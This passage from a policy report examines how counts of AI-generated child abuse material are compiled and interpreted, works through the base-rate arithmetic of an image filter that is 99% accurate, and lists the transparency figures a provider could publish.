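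The number of AI-related reports depends heavily on what NCMEC includes. NCMEC received 4,700 in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. For 2025, one version of its page on generative AI gives 1.5 million, and another, *Generative AI (GAI)*, gives more than 400,000. The larger total includes 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI services about suspected abuse images in training data. Those reports contained nothing that police could act on. The rise from 2024 was therefore either 22-fold or sixfold.

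The smaller total breaks down as follows.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies said they had found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and a written request to try to generate CSAM | More than 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an existing CSAM file, with no written request included | More than 145,000 |
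| Other uses, such as chats | More than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | More than 200,000 |

About half of these reports don't explain how anyone used AI. NCMEC named 12 companies, among those that sent at least 100 reports of any kind in 2025, whose reports mostly contained too little information to work out where the offence had happened. They included xAI, Amazon's AI services and Invoke. Amazon and Invoke had signed the Safety by Design commitments. NCMEC says reports from xAI and Amazon improved considerably in early 2026.

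Companies also rarely identify AI material themselves. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked about 11,000 files as AI-made, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. If a company started marking these files more consistently, its problem would seem to be growing even if nothing else had changed.

Reports can also rise because a safeguard is working. If a provider blocks a user's attempt to make an abuse image and reports the user, NCMEC's total goes up by one even though no new image exists. A provider that does no checking may file no reports.

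Counts of victims measure the harm the restrictions are meant to prevent more directly. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom investigators have identified as victims of AI-made CSAM. This is a minimum, because it includes only children the police recognised.

In Britain, children can report sexual images of themselves through the Report Remove service. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may come from ordinary editing software, and children who don't know about an image can't report it. Still, a fall in this figure would be a better sign than a fall in NCMEC's reports, provided children kept using the service as much as before.

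### A filter that is right 99% of the time

In a hypothetical example, a hosted service makes 10 million images a day, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are prohibited. It checks each finished image with a filter that misses 1% of prohibited images and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. Each day, the filter would miss 100 prohibited images and wrongly flag 99,900 permitted ones.

| Images made in a day | Blocked | Released |
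|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prohibited | 9,900 | 100 |
| 9,990,000 permitted | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |

The service releases 100 prohibited images a day, or 36,500 a year, and blocks 99,900 permitted ones a day. Only about 9% of the images it blocks are prohibited, because permitted images outnumber prohibited ones by 999 to 1.

The provider could make the filter stricter. If the filter then missed only 0.1% of prohibited images but wrongly flagged 5% of permitted ones, it would let through 10 prohibited images and block 499,500 permitted ones each day. Which setting is better depends on the type of image. Blocking thousands of lawful pictures may be justified to stop one abuse image of a real child, but it makes little sense if the only concern is whether a picture of an invented adult needs an 18+ label.

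People can't review all the flagged images either. At 30 seconds each, the 109,800 images that the first filter blocks each day would take 915 hours to review, or more than 110 eight-hour shifts.

The filter's misses are much harder to measure than its wrongful blocks. A reviewer who looks at 1,000 blocked images will find about 910 that should have been released. But only about one in 99,000 released images is prohibited, so a random check of 10,000 has roughly a 90% chance of finding none. A provider could honestly report a clean audit while releasing 100 prohibited images a day. It would need to check around 300,000 released images to expect to find three. Alternatively, it could test the filter on images it already knows to be prohibited, but for CSAM this requires legal permission.

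Tokyo's reviewers work on a much smaller scale. In April 2026 the city asked 13 people from the book trade about each of three comics. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's record of the hearing lists 32 opinions in favour of designation, six against and one undecided. The 13 did not fully agree on any of the comics, even though they could judge each one as a whole. Measuring a filter's error rate requires a right answer for every picture, and experienced people may not agree on the answer for borderline ones.

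If Tokyo misjudged 1% of the 97 titles it bought that spring, it would make about one mistake. The publisher would know which book it was and could dispute the decision. A user whose lawful picture is among the 99,900 blocked by mistake may not learn why, and a person shown in one of the 100 images released by mistake may never find out that it exists.

### Figures that a provider should publish

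A provider could publish these figures without revealing how to get around its safeguards:

- **Volume:** images made and images blocked, with separate totals for suspected minors, real people and unlabelled sexual pictures of invented adults.
- **Errors:** the share of prohibited images that the filter misses and of permitted images that it blocks, with the sample sizes and who did the testing.
- **Minors' access:** how often test accounts set up as a minor's could get 18+ pictures, and how many adults the age check wrongly restricted.
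- **Complaints:** how many people reported images of themselves, how many reports the provider confirmed, and the typical and longest times it took to act.
- **Reports to authorities:** the number of reports, distinct accounts and unique files, the share with enough information to investigate, and a separate total for training data.
- **Appeals:** how many users challenged a blocked picture or a suspension, and how often the provider reversed its decision.
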